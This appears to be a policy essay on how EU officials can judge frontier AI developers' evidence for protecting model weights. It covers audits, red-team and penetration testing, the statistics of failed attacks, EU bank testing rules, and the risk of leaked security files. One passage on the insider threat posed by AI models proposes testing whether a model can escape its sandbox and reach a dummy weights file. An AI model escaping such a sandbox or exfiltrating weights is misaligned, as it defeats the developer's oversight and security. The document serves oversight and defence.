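Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists a SOC 2 Type 2 report and an ISO 27001 certificate among the company's credentials. It also says that third-party audits of the initial design for the company's stronger weight protections, known as ASL-3, produced important suggestions for improvement, but it doesn't name the auditors or describe the suggestions. Because those audits covered the design, they don't show how well the finished controls worked.

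An auditor could find that a company fully met ASL-3 without showing that it met a Security Goal under the Code. ASL-3 excludes "sophisticated insiders", whom Anthropic defines as people who have persistent access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. The Code's insiders include senior researchers, some of whom presumably have such access. Anthropic may have set a broader goal in its confidential Model Report, but an official would have to check that the auditors tested against it.

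In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it had dropped its lists of required controls for each level because they were too rigid. The change lets engineers replace a weak control quickly, but without a fixed standard, an official may be unable to compare one year's audit with the next.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report again listed ten notable controls for protecting weights, including limits on outgoing traffic and approval by a second person. The public version redacts caveats on six of them without identifying which six, according to the security blog rud.is in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic also acknowledged that neither it nor any other frontier developer could yet defend against sophisticated insiders and state attackers with novel techniques.

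A reader can't tell whether those six caveats are trivial, but an auditor with the full text could. There is a precedent in a related field. When Anthropic (2025) reported on the risk that its models might sabotage its work, it gave METR all the redacted text and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) also drew on an unredacted version and discussed the public redactions. Neither was a security audit, but a security auditor could comment on redacted caveats in the same way.

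Whether outsiders review such reports still depends largely on the company. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic says it aims to have credible independent parties review its risk reports. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, can demand an outside audit of the reports. The Trust had not done so as of August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

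### When the company pays the auditor

The audited company usually chooses and pays its auditor. Even if the fee doesn't depend on the result, the auditor may expect to lose next year's contract if the report is harsh. The energy company Enron is the best-known example. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned $25 million from Enron for auditing and $27 million for consulting, according to Brundage and colleagues, and so ended up auditing work that it had helped to design. Andersen was a famous firm, so hiring a well-known auditor is not much protection against this conflict of interest.

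Brundage and colleagues want insurers, regulators or an industry levy considered as alternative sources of funding for audits, and at AAL-3 they would not let the audited company pay at all. They do not recommend a particular option because there is little evidence about how well the alternatives work.

In the meantime, a provider can weaken the auditor's incentive to please it by appointing the auditor for several years, giving up the right to dismiss the auditor over a finding, buying no consulting from the auditor's firm and disclosing what share of the firm's revenue it provides. An official can also give more weight to the exceptions in a report, meaning the failures the auditor found, than to a clean opinion. Payment makes a clean opinion less convincing, but an auditor has little reason to invent failures that embarrass a client.

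Reviewers sometimes criticise a company even when they depend on its goodwill. METR needs Anthropic's cooperation to see confidential material, yet METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company had not adequately supported its case. One report from one reviewer does not show that such public disagreement is normal.

Invented evidence would be worse than a lenient auditor. In March 2026 an anonymous writer, DeepDelver (2026), alleged in *Delve* that Delve, a start-up that sold automated compliance services, fabricated evidence of its clients' compliance and wrote auditors' conclusions that audit firms simply approved. Delve disputed this and attributed the similarities between reports to standard industry templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. The accountancy commentator Oliver, in *SOC 2 as a Service or a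 Scam*, found the allegations specific enough to take seriously but had not verified them. The allegations therefore don't establish that Delve did anything wrong, but they describe a kind of fraud that an official should be able to rule out.

A provider could face consequences even if it knew nothing about such a fraud. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warned that companies that relied on flawed certifications may face liability. The AI Act also allows fines for negligently misleading replies to formal requests, which gives a provider another reason to check how its auditor worked.

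Two audit reports may describe an access review in the same words because they used the same template, but a template can't easily explain identical dates, sample sizes and exceptions at two different companies. An official checking a single report can question the auditor about who collected the evidence and whether he took it from the live system or received it as a screenshot. She can then pick one of the 25 requests in his sample and ask to see the original log entry. If the answers don't satisfy her, experts appointed by the Commission could repeat the test.

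## Using penetration tests and red-team exercises as evidence

An auditor checks whether a company's controls worked as described, while a tester tries to get past them and may find a way in that nobody had thought to guard. If testers reach the model's weights even once, they disprove the claim that outsiders can't, but a failed attempt is much weaker evidence of security than the provider will probably suggest.

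### How the tests work

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a defined set of systems within a limited time. Suppose the provider of Model X wants to test the software through which its other systems reach the stored weights. It hires two testers for two weeks, and both sides sign rules of engagement that set out which systems the testers may attack, by what methods and at what hours, whom they must call if something breaks, and how they must handle any data they obtain. The provider's security team usually knows about the test. The testers look for flaws, confirm each one as far as the rules allow, and write a report that rates the flaws by severity and recommends repairs. A good contract also pays them to return and check the repairs.

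A test like this can find many flaws in one place but reveals little about anything outside it. The recitals of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which governs the testing of banks, describe conventional penetration tests as detailed and useful but often confined to a single system. Such tests don't assess a targeted attack on a whole organisation, including its people and processes. The storage software could pass its test even if a thief could get in with an administrator's stolen password.

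A red-team exercise starts from an attacker and an objective. The testers might imitate the criminal group described in the Code and try to copy Model X's weights by any route the rules permit. Only a few people in the company know, so the exercise also tests whether the security team notices the intruders and stops them. The report is a history of the attack, with the routes that worked, the routes that didn't, and what the defenders saw along the way. It is not an inventory of flaws, because a team that finds one way in has little reason to look for ten others. A provider therefore needs penetration tests as well.

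The target should be a dummy file of the same size as the weights, kept in the same storage. Testers who copied the real weights would create another copy to protect. A dummy also makes success easy to verify, because the testers can present the file outside the company's network. *GreyZone* (2026), which covers attacks on AI agents, applies a similar standard. It requires evidence that private information reached someone unauthorised, and an agent's statement that it disclosed the information is not enough.

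An official who reads that a provider "conducted extensive red-teaming" should check that somebody attacked the network and not only the model's safeguards.

### The other tests in Appendix 4.5

Appendix 4.5 of the European Commission's Code calls for "frequent red-teaming as appropriate to mitigate systemic risks" but doesn't define "frequent". The stated objective is to validate the management of both network and physical access, so an exercise that doesn't test physical entry to a data centre covers only part of it.

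The entry doesn't require outside testers either. In-house testers know the systems and can work all year, but they may share the assumptions of the engineers who built the defences. The AI Office may also see less of their findings, because Measure 7.4 covers only reviews by independent outsiders. A signatory has to describe its red-teaming in the Model Report, since the Code counts it as a security mitigation, but the description could omit the results. If a provider reports only that it runs four exercises a year, the AI Office should ask what the results were.

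The appendix also requires competitive bug bounty programmes, again "as appropriate". A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who find and report flaws. It can attract hundreds of people with different skills, which no hired team can match. But the Code's version covers only public-facing endpoints, where customers' software connects to the company's systems. The storage for the weights should not be among them, so a bounty tests only the company's outer defences.

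A bounty that produces no reports may mean the software is sound, or that the rewards were too low for anyone to bother. Medical researchers face the same problem when nobody in a drug trial reports a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients took part and for how long. An official assessing a bounty can ask how many people submitted anything, what the company paid for a serious flaw, and how long the programme has been open.

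Another entry calls for periodic personnel integrity testing to validate the defences against insiders. The Code doesn't explain the term, but it presumably means staging a situation in which employees ought to refuse a request or report it, and counting how many do. Testers can't apply the pressure that a real spy might. The *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025) from the European Central Bank, which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, lists blackmail and harming, threatening or bribing employees among the actions that a testing contract should forbid. A test therefore can't show whether a senior engineer would refuse a bribe of EUR 500,000, and the provider's claim about insiders has to rest mainly on controls that would still work if she accepted, such as approval by a second person.

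Integrity tests of staff also leave out the AI models that the Code counts as insiders. To test these, a provider could start an exercise inside the sandbox and see whether the model can get out and reach a dummy file. A model may behave differently each time, so one run isn't enough. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) recommends reporting the number of trials, the success rate, the model's configuration and the tools it could use. A single escape would show that the sandbox can fail, but the engineers still need to know how often it fails.

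### How little a clean result proves

Suppose testers have tried three times to reach Model X's weights and failed each time. The provider can truthfully write that "no tester has ever reached the weights", even if its security is quite poor.

Assume that each attempt has the same chance *p* of success and that the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the others. The chance that *n* attempts all fail is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives

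*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This is the 95% upper bound, meaning that if the true success rate were any higher, a clean record would occur less than 5% of the time. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derived the same bound for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a particular harm.

| Attempts, all of them failures | Highest success rate that remains plausible |
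| --- | --- |
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |

The attackers' true success rate could be far below 63%, even close to zero, and other evidence may suggest that it is. But the three failed attempts alone can't rule out a defence that fails more often than it holds. Carter and Woolson similarly cautioned against inferring that a treatment is harmless because a small trial found no harm.

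It takes 59 clean attempts to bring the bound down to about 5%. Running them one after another as two-week tests would take more than two years, and the company would have rebuilt much of its network in the meantime. Even 5% is not very reassuring if the attacker can keep trying, because 14 independent attempts at that rate give a better than even chance of at least one success.

Real attempts aren't independent, which usually makes a clean record weaker evidence than the table suggests. The same testers bring the same skills, tools and blind spots to every attempt. If the first fails because nobody on the team understands the storage system, the next four will probably fail for the same reason, and the five together provide little more evidence than one. The chance of success also changes between attempts, because testers learn from their failures and defenders who catch one attempt watch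 more closely for the next. The attempts also aren't a random sample of what criminals would do, since a criminal group may know of a flaw the testers don't.

AI agents can make hundreds of attempts to break in overnight, so a provider using automated testing could soon report a very large number of attempts. But a thousand runs of one model with the same instructions may all miss the same flaw. The records may also be unreliable. *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) argues that improving assurance is now more useful than improving these tools' ability to break in, and relates assurance to tamper-evident logs and records of where evidence came from. An official who receives results from an automated tester can ask for the logs and for proof that nobody has edited them.

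Some attempts should not count. *GreyZone* distinguishes unsuccessful attacks from runs with insufficient evidence, because a timeout or a failure to deliver the attack doesn't show that the target resisted. Suppose a provider reports ten failed attacks, but four never ran because the testers' own server was down. Only six should count, which raises the upper bound from 26% to 39%.

The reason an attack failed is often more informative than the number of attacks that failed. If a tester reached the checkpoint in front of the weights, the checkpoint refused the connection and the security team called within the hour, the official has direct evidence about both the checkpoint and the team's response. If the tester ran out of time, the official has almost none.

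### Four person-weeks against 170

Two testers working for two weeks put in four person-weeks. If the Code's "several months" means four, its ten outside attackers put in about 170 person-weeks, more than forty times as much. At three months the figure would be 130, and at six months 260. A provider that cites a two-week test as evidence that it could stop this group is relying on a much smaller effort than the group's.

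Testers may not have enough time even for the final step. In a two-week test, copying out a one-terabyte file at the capped rate would leave only about two and a half days for everything else.

Cost is a weak justification for the difference. The attackers' budget of EUR 1 million comes to about EUR 5,800 per person-week. Good testers may cost more, but a company that spends tens or hundreds of millions on training a model could pay for a much longer exercise. Skilled testers are harder to find than the money, and a long exercise on live systems carries its own risks.

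A cheaper way to narrow the gap is to assume that the attackers have already got in. The testers start with an ordinary employee's account and laptop, and spend all their time on the defences between that laptop and the weights. The exercise can't show how hard it is to get in, but it properly tests the inner defences, which the company depends on once an attacker has an employee's password.

The provider can also divide the attack into staged objectives. For Model X, these might be to reach the research network, reach the storage system, open the dummy file and get it out of the company. If the testers are stuck at one stage for too long, the provider lets them through and records that it did so. Testers of banks call this a leg-up. Without it, one strong control at the start would leave everything behind it untested, and the official would not learn what happens if that control fails.

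The EU's rules for banks require a team of at least three testers and at least 12 weeks of active testing. If all three work full time, that is 36 person-weeks, about a fifth of the Code's 170. If real attackers would spend two-thirds of their time getting in and finding their way around, testers who start on the inside have to match only the remaining third, about 58 person-weeks, and 36 is about three-fifths of that. The two-thirds is an assumption, and a provider that relies on such a figure should explain where it came from.

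Person-weeks are a crude measure because two skilled people can outperform ten mediocre ones, and AI agents now do some of the work for both testers and attackers. If the testers' contract forbids AI tools that attackers would use, person-weeks will understate the gap between the test and a real attack.

### How the EU tests its banks

Large banks in the EU must undergo red-team exercises that a public authority follows from start to finish. The law calls them threat-led penetration tests (TLPT). Article 26 of the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT* (2022), requires selected financial firms to run one at least every three years on the live systems behind their critical services. A 2025 delegated regulation sets out the procedure.

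The authority notifies the bank and appoints a test manager to oversee the exercise, and a control team inside the bank runs it. The European Commission wants this team to be as small as possible, because defenders who know about a test are more alert than usual. Those involved use a code name for the exercise. Some members of the control team need to be senior enough to hear when the security team detects something, so they can stop the bank from raising a false alarm with the authorities.

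The bank then hires an outside firm to gather threat intelligence, which typically takes about four weeks. The firm works out who is likely to attack the bank and what those attackers could find out about it, such as staff passwords that have already leaked. It proposes scenarios, and the head of the control team chooses at least three. No more than one may be based on a possible future threat instead of known ones.

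In the live test, the testers pursue agreed objectives, known as flags, for at least 12 weeks. They report weekly to the control team and the test manager. The head of the control team can suspend the test to avoid, for example, crashing a bank's payment system.

The testers have four weeks after the live test ends to submit their report, which covers the flags they reached and missed, the routes that failed and any leg-ups. The security team, which has only now learned of the exercise, writes its own report on what it detected, supported by log entries. The two teams also replay the attack together. Comparing the two accounts shows how long the testers were inside before anyone noticed, which they can't establish alone.

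The authority receives a summary of the findings, a remediation plan and documents showing that the bank followed the procedure. The plan must give the root cause of each shortcoming, the proposed repair, when it should be finished and who is responsible. The authority can avoid holding the most dangerous details by asking for the summary and both teams' reports without sensitive information. The European Commission defines sensitive information as including anything an attacker could readily use against the bank's systems.

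Finally, the authority issues an attestation, mainly so that authorities in other countries will recognise the test. It confirms that the bank carried out the test according to the rules. It must list the dates, the functions tested, any use of internal testers and the documents that the authority examined, but it doesn't have to assess the bank's security. A bank can receive an attestation even if the testers reached every flag. The ECB treats a breach of secrecy as a possible reason to withhold one, so a bank with excellent defences can be refused if its security team found out about the test in advance. For the largest banks, a separate supervisory team assesses the results and the remediation plan.

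### What would work for AI developers

Much of the procedure would suit a frontier AI developer with few changes. Its security team is as likely as a bank's to behave differently if it expects a test, so the small control team and the secrecy make sense. Flags and leg-ups work as well when the target is a file of weights. The rules also cover outside suppliers whose systems support the bank's critical services, while leaving the bank fully responsible for compliance. A developer that rents its data centres needs a similar arrangement, or the exercise will not cover the supplier's systems.

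An AI developer would have less threat intelligence than a bank, because criminals have been attacking banks for decades, whereas RAND found very few leaks of leading models. The developer's scenarios would have to rely more on judgement, so a limit of one imagined scenario might be too strict. A bank's scenarios must cover interrupted services, corrupted data and stolen information, while a developer testing its protection against theft would want most of its scenarios to involve stealing weights.

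The timetable for testing banks is too slow for frontier AI. A bank has up to six months from the first notification to define the scope. If it uses all the time allowed at each stage, and the live test lasts the minimum 12 weeks, about 14 months pass before the authority receives the summary. By then, an AI developer may have replaced the model and moved it to another data centre. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks, and they propose extra reviews after major changes. One full exercise a year, with shorter tests whenever the company changes how it stores or serves the weights, would fit the Code's term "frequent" better than one every three years.

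The authority's involvement is the hardest part of the banking model to transfer. A bank's summary is credible partly because the authority's test manager approved the scope and scenarios and followed the attack week by week. If an AI developer ran the same exercise alone and sent the AI Office the same summary, the Office would have much less reason to believe it. The AI Act has no equivalent of DORA's Article 26, so the AI Office can't issue a DORA attestation or order this kind of test under the banking rules. A developer could still invite the Office to comment on the scope and attend the weekly meetings.

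The AI Office would need staff to accept such invitations. The European Commission's rules for banks describe having at least two test managers per test as valuable, and encourage authorities not to let them supervise the same bank during the test. If 15 providers each ran one exercise a year, the AI Office would have to fill 30 of these roles with people who understand both network security and AI infrastructure. An outside expert trusted by both sides could do part of the job, but would need a contract that allows them to speak freely to the AI Office.

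### What an official should ask for

Austria's financial supervisor has published its expectations for ordinary security tests, which are simpler than the exercises for large banks. The FMA's *DORA* page lists testing plans, a defined scope, rules for conducting the tests, reports with severities and repairs, and proof that the flaws are gone. An official assessing an AI provider could start from that list and ask for the following:

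- The rules of engagement, including forbidden methods. Real attackers won't observe them, so each restriction is a gap in the evidence.
- The systems that the company excluded, with the reasons. "Too fragile to test" is an honest answer but a worrying one if the system holds weights.
- The testers' starting access and every leg-up. Without these, she can't tell whether they broke through a control or walked round it with permission.
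- The number of attempts that actually ran, and what stopped each of them.
- The time to detection and the time to response, from the security team's logs as well as the testers' notes. An alert that nobody read for a week is not a detection.
- The findings by severity, with the root cause and the date of repair for each.
- The results of retests, preferably by the original testers. An engineer who closes a ticket may have fixed only the example in the report.

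The provider of Model X could cover most of this in one paragraph:

> From 4 May to 24 July 2026, three outside testers worked full time, starting from an ordinary employee's account. They reached the research network without help and the storage system after being helped once. The security team first noticed them on day 19. The testers later began to copy out a one-terabyte dummy file, at the capped rate of one megabyte per second, and the security team stopped the transfer after 31 hours. The rules excluded one data centre and all contact with employees. The testers reported 14 flaws, three of them severe. The company has repaired 11, including the severe ones, and the testers have confirmed nine of the repairs.

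The official can calculate from this that about 112 gigabytes, or 11% of the file, left the company in 31 hours at that rate. That supports the argument that the team can stop a theft in time. If the intruders had first compressed the file to a quarter of its size, they would have had 45% of it, and the argument would be much weaker.

She should also ask why nobody noticed three intruders for 18 days, and whether the security team had guessed by July that it was being tested. The testers weren't allowed to contact employees, so the exercise didn't test whether staff could be tricked, which the attackers described in the Code would surely try. The untested data centre may hold copies of the weights. Three flaws remain open, and she has only the company's word that two of the others were fixed.

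## How much a leaked security file would help an attacker

An attacker who obtained the provider's paragraph on Model X's red-team exercise would learn that nobody tested one data centre and that three flaws remain unfixed. How much a leak would help him depends on which part of the security file he has and how quickly the provider can change what that part describes.

### When secrecy helps the defender

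The Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in the 19th century that a system for encrypting messages should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The American mathematician Claude Shannon later put this as "the enemy knows the system". Part of the reason is that a user can replace a stolen key in minutes, whereas replacing a cipher that thousands of people use may take years.

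Kerckhoffs's principle is that designers should not rely on a design staying secret. They may still keep it secret, so the principle is not a reason to publish everything, though people sometimes cite it as one.

Suppose the system that stores Model X's weights raises an alert when anyone copies out more than 50 gigabytes in a day. A thief who doesn't know this will probably copy at the capped rate, about 86 gigabytes a day, and set off the alert on the first day. A thief who has read the configuration can copy 40 gigabytes a day and take the whole terabyte in 25 days without an alert. An engineer who follows Kerckhoffs's principle would add a second alert at 100 gigabytes a month. Even a thief who knew about both alerts would then need ten months to copy the weights without setting one off.

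In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), Peter Swire, a law professor and former White House privacy official, tried to explain why computer scientists say "there is no security through obscurity" while soldiers say "loose lips sink ships". He argued that hiding a defence works best against a first attack, and much less well if attackers can try repeatedly with little effort or risk and learn from each attempt. His model rates such factors only as high or low. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) highlighted his example of surveillance, where secrecy helps the eavesdropper a great deal, presumably because the people under surveillance learn almost nothing about the tap from any one call.

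At the other extreme, publishing an encryption algorithm gives attackers little help. They can run it on their own computers and attack it millions of times without setting off an alarm, so they would soon work out anything the designer had hidden. Publishing it also lets experts around the world look for mistakes.

A provider's internal network is more like the wiretap. A thief can't practise on a copy of it, and each attempt on the real one may alert the security team. Few outside experts would study one company's server layout for free. By Swire's reasoning, the network's details are therefore worth hiding. Secrecy is less useful for anything visible from the internet, which AI agents can now probe cheaply and continuously, so a provider should assume that attackers already know about it.

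Dave Aitel (2004), of the security company Immunity, objected to Swire's comparison of computer security with physical security. He pointed out that people notice when somebody steals a chair, and asked, "Do you know if you got hacked today?" This makes secrecy a riskier defence than it looks, because a company may keep relying on a hidden alert threshold for a year after someone has copied the file that contains it.

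The slogans Swire compared mostly concern public disclosure. If only the AI Office receives the file, fewer people will check it for mistakes, and it will help an attacker only if he gets a copy.

### What each part of the file gives away

| Part of the file | What an attacker gains | How long it stays useful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Principles, such as "nobody can open the weights alone" | Very little, since the Code publishes similar aims | Indefinitely |
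| List of controls, with measured results | Which defences to prepare for, and which are missing | Until the company adds or replaces controls, often a year or more |
| Configurations | Server names, privileged accounts and alert thresholds | Until engineers change them, which may take days or months |
| Unrepaired findings | A way in that somebody has already tested | Until the repair |
| Names of key staff | Whom to trick, bribe or threaten | For as long as those people keep their jobs |

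The last column matters because a company that knows about a leak can limit the damage. It can change a threshold the same afternoon. Renaming 400 storage locations and moving the weights to different servers would take much longer, and the company can't simply replace its senior engineers.

Many employees' names are already public. An employee's online profile may show that she works on the company's infrastructure, but the security file might show that she is one of only two people who can approve access to the weights. An official usually needs only the number of approvers and their roles, so the provider can leave out the names while barely weakening the evidence.

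Parts of a security file that look harmless on their own can help an attacker when combined. A list of controls might include a rule that two people must approve each request, and a staff rota might show who is on duty at night. With both, an attacker knows which two people to target and when. The provider should therefore assess the risk of the whole file, including what it sent last year.

### An illustrative calculation

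A simple calculation can help decide whether sharing a file reduces the risk of theft. The numbers here are invented, and a real provider would struggle to estimate any of them.

Suppose thieves have a 5% chance of stealing Model X's weights this year, and a leak of the AI Office's copy of the security file would raise that to 8%. If the copy has a 2% chance of leaking this year, sharing it raises the overall chance of theft by 2% of three percentage points, or 0.06 points.

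But suppose the official review has a 10% chance of finding a flaw the company missed, and that fixing it would cut the thieves' chance of success by two percentage points. The expected benefit is 10% of two, or 0.2 points, so sharing the file reduces the risk overall.

In general, let *q* be the yearly chance of a leak and *d* the increase in the thieves' chance of success after one. Let *r* be the chance that the review finds a flaw and *g* the reduction that comes from repairing it. Sharing reduces the risk when

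*q* × *d* < *r* × *g*

With the numbers above, this holds until the leak chance reaches 0.2 ÷ 3, or about 6.7% a year. Changing one or two of the assumptions can reverse the answer:

| Case | Cost at a 2% leak chance | Benefit | Leak chance at which sharing stops paying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original example | 0.06 points | 0.2 points | 6.7% |
| The review has only a 1% chance of finding a flaw | 0.06 points | 0.02 points | 0.67% |
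| The file includes server names, and a leak adds 10 points | 0.2 points | 0.2 points | 2% |
| The file describes a flaw that stays open all year, and a leak adds 35 points | 0.7 points | 0.2 points | 0.57% |

In the second row, nobody at the AI Office has the time or skill to find a flaw, so the same file, with the same risk of leaking, does more harm than good. The calculation leaves out some benefits. Engineers may check their work more carefully if they know an official will read it, and the AI Office needs evidence to enforce the law.

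*q* should include only the risk added by the copy in Brussels, because the provider's own copy could leak too. But a thief who breaks into the provider to read the file is already inside the network he wants to rob, whereas the Brussels copy could help someone who has no access.

It also helps to calculate the risk and benefit of each addition to the file separately. In the third row, including the server names raises the risk by 0.14 points. Since the official can't check the names from her desk, they might raise her chance of finding a flaw only from 10% to 10.5%, a benefit of 0.01 points.

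A signatory must still include everything the Code requires in the Model Report. The calculation helps with choices the Code leaves open, mainly how much detail to give and when.

### How unrepaired findings change the answer

The last row of the table assumes that the flaw stays open all year. If the company repairs it within 30 days, the chance that the file leaks in that time is about 0.16%. The total harm from sharing, including the smaller harm from a leak later in the year, is then at most 0.11 points, so the benefit of sharing again outweighs the harm. Withholding the flaw's location until the repair would bring the harm back to about 0.06 points.

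Thirty days is still long enough for a capable attacker. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for the EU's institutions, warned that AI tools now find and exploit flaws too fast for the usual repair cycle (*AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now*). It cited a Google estimate that the mean time to exploit a newly disclosed flaw has fallen to minus seven days, meaning attackers typically use it before a repair exists. That figure is for newly disclosed software flaws in general. A weakness in one company's private network is harder to find from outside, so a written description of it would be very valuable to an attacker.

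The company already knows about an unrepaired finding, so the official helps only if she gets the company to repair it sooner. Suppose leaving the flaw open for a year would add four percentage points to the thieves' chance of success, because they might find it unaided. If her questions bring the repair forward by six months, they reduce that chance by about two points, more than the 0.7 points that sharing every detail would add.

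Keeping open flaws secret therefore works well if the company repairs them quickly, but it also shields a slow company from scrutiny. For most purposes, the official doesn't need to know where a flaw is. She can tell when a serious flaw has been open for too long if she knows its severity, when testers found it and the company's deadline for repairing it. She can ask for the technical details after the repair, when they are nearly useless to an attacker.

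### Break-ins at regulators

Attackers have obtained confidential documents from a regulator before. In December 2020, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) disclosed a cyberattack while it was assessing COVID-19 vaccines. Its initial review found that the intruders had accessed a limited number of third-party documents. In a statement quoted by Security Affairs, Pfizer and BioNTech said these included documents from the regulatory submission for their vaccine.

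Some of the documents later appeared on the internet. The EMA found that they included internal emails about evaluating vaccines, and that the perpetrators had altered some of the correspondence in ways that could undermine trust. Someone who stole a security file could likewise add an invented flaw to the file before publishing it. The provider and the AI Office could expose the forgery more easily if both had kept a digital fingerprint of the original.

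A closer parallel to the loss of a security file is a 2024 break-in at an online tool that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency ran for chemical facilities to submit their security plans. CISA (2024) told the companies in a letter that an intruder had targeted the tool from 23 to 26 January and might have reached site security plans and vulnerability assessments. According to SC Media's *CISA hack exposed data of chemical facilities*, the data potentially included reports on how facilities had dealt with their weak points. It also covered people whom companies had submitted for vetting as far back as December 2015.

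CISA found no evidence that anyone had taken data or, according to Security Affairs (2024), that the intruder had got beyond the device used to get in. The intrusion shows that such a store can attract an attacker, but not that the plans leaked. The letter is dated 20 June, almost five months after the intrusion, although The Record had broken the story in March (*CISA confirms hackers may have accessed data from chemical facilities*). A facility that first heard of the problem in June had lost months in which it could have changed its locks and passwords.

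If 15 providers' files were in separate stores, each with an independent 2% chance of leaking in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be 26%. If all 15 files were in a single store with the same 2% chance, a leak would be much less likely but could expose all of them. The expected harm to each provider would be the same in both cases. However, a thief has more reason to attack the single store, so 2% may be too low for it.

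The AI Office is part of the European Commission, which disclosed three attacks on its systems in 2026. The Commission found traces of the first on 30 January in the system that manages its staff's mobile devices. The attack may have exposed staff names and phone numbers, but The Paypers (2026) reported that the Commission contained it within nine hours and found no compromised phones.

The second attack, in March, began when the Commission unknowingly installed a tampered version of Trivy, a program it used to scan software for flaws. CERT-EU (2026) concluded with high confidence that this was how the attackers obtained a key to one of the Commission's cloud accounts on 19 March. The first alerts came five days later. The attackers took about 92 gigabytes of compressed data from the service behind the EU's public websites, and an extortion group published it on 28 March. The breach affected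 up to 71 clients of the service, at least 29 of them EU bodies outside the Commission. The key could have let the attackers move into other Commission accounts, but CERT-EU found no sign that they had, and the Commission reported that its internal systems were unaffected.

The Commission detected the third attack, which used AI, on 22 October. *European Commission Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattack Disrupted Services* (Arghire, 2026) reported on 20 November that the Commission had no evidence of a data breach. Three days later, the Commission warned users of a training website that names and email addresses had leaked (ABC News, *European Commission warns EU Academy users of data leak after AI-driven cyberattack*, 2026). A spokesperson declined to confirm that the attack was under control. *China-backed hackers suspected behind EU Commission cyberattack* (Euronews, 2026) reported suspicions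 that the Chinese state had backed the attackers. State-backed attackers would have far more use for a provider's security file than for the names and email addresses of people taking online courses.

A provider told there is "no evidence" of a leak should ask what the investigators were able to check. It may be wise to change the most sensitive settings without waiting for the answer.

None of these public accounts mentions files from AI providers, and most of the data known to have leaked was much less sensitive than a security file. The accounts also don't give enough information to calculate a yearly leak rate. CERT-EU responded to nine significant incidents across the EU's institutions and agencies in 2025, but an incident can be significant without exposing a confidential file.

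If the Commission suffers three such intrusions a year, keeping the chance of a leak below 6.7% requires each to have less than about a 2.3% chance of reaching the security files. That seems achievable if the AI Office, which has a legal duty to secure what it holds, keeps the files well away from websites and ordinary office systems, but optimistic if they are in a shared folder that hundreds of officials can open.

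### The dispute over reporting exploited flaws

The EU has had a similar argument about the Cyber Resilience Act, its law on the security of products such as software and connected devices. The law requires manufacturers to report a flaw in their products to the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting it, which is often before a fix exists.

Dozens of cybersecurity experts objected in an open letter in October 2023, when the law was still a draft. They warned that many government agencies would gain access to a running database of unrepaired flaws, which would be a tempting target for hackers. They also warned that agencies might use the flaws for surveillance. The experts wanted manufacturers to report flaws only after a remedy was available.

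Lawmakers kept the 24-hour deadline, partly because authorities that know about an attack can warn others who use the same product. But they also adopted safeguards, which are described in *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) from ENISA, the EU cybersecurity agency that runs the reporting platform. The manufacturer sends an early warning within 24 hours, and general information with an initial assessment within 72 hours. The final report isn't due until 14 days after a remedy is available. The national response team that receives a report normally passes it to its counterparts in the other countries where the product is on sale, but it can delay this in exceptional circumstances, under conditions set by a separate regulation.

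These safeguards address only part of the objection. Even general information can show a skilled attacker where to look, and reports about a product sold throughout the EU could go to 27 national teams plus ENISA. If each of these 28 recipients had an independent 0.5% chance of leaking a report in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 13%. A provider's security file goes to fewer recipients, and it is worth keeping the number low.

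Reporting began on 11 September 2026, and *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (Markovic, 2026) confirmed that the platform was live three days later. By early December it had been running for less than three months, which is too short to settle the dispute. Even a platform with a 20% yearly chance of leaking would have about a 95% chance of no leak in its first three months.

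The case for early reporting is weaker for flaws in a frontier developer's private network. When the Cyber Resilience Act requires an early report, at least one attacker already knows about the flaw, and a warning may let thousands of customers protect themselves. When a red team finds a way to Model X's weights, attackers may not know about it, and the developer, the only organisation that can fix it, already knows. The exception is a flaw in equipment or software that other AI developers also use, because a warning could protect them too.

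### Secrecy can also hide weak security

Cryptographers have long treated a secret algorithm as a warning sign, because sellers of worthless encryption products often claim that their method is too sensitive to reveal. An AI provider might use the same excuse. In a follow-up article, *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, Swire distinguished the security motive for secrecy from the competitive one. A company may hide its methods to stay ahead of rivals, or hide a failed test because it is embarrassing. In both cases it can truthfully say that publication would help attackers.

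If a provider withholds a detail because it is "security-sensitive", an official can ask what an attacker would do with it. That label alone is too vague to assess, since it could be applied to anything. A specific answer would be that the attacker would learn which alert threshold to stay under. The official can then ask why the provider relies on a threshold that stops working once someone knows it. The official should be especially doubtful if the provider withholds results, such as how many attempted attacks succeeded or how long a flaw has been open, because these are usually more useful to the official than to an attacker.

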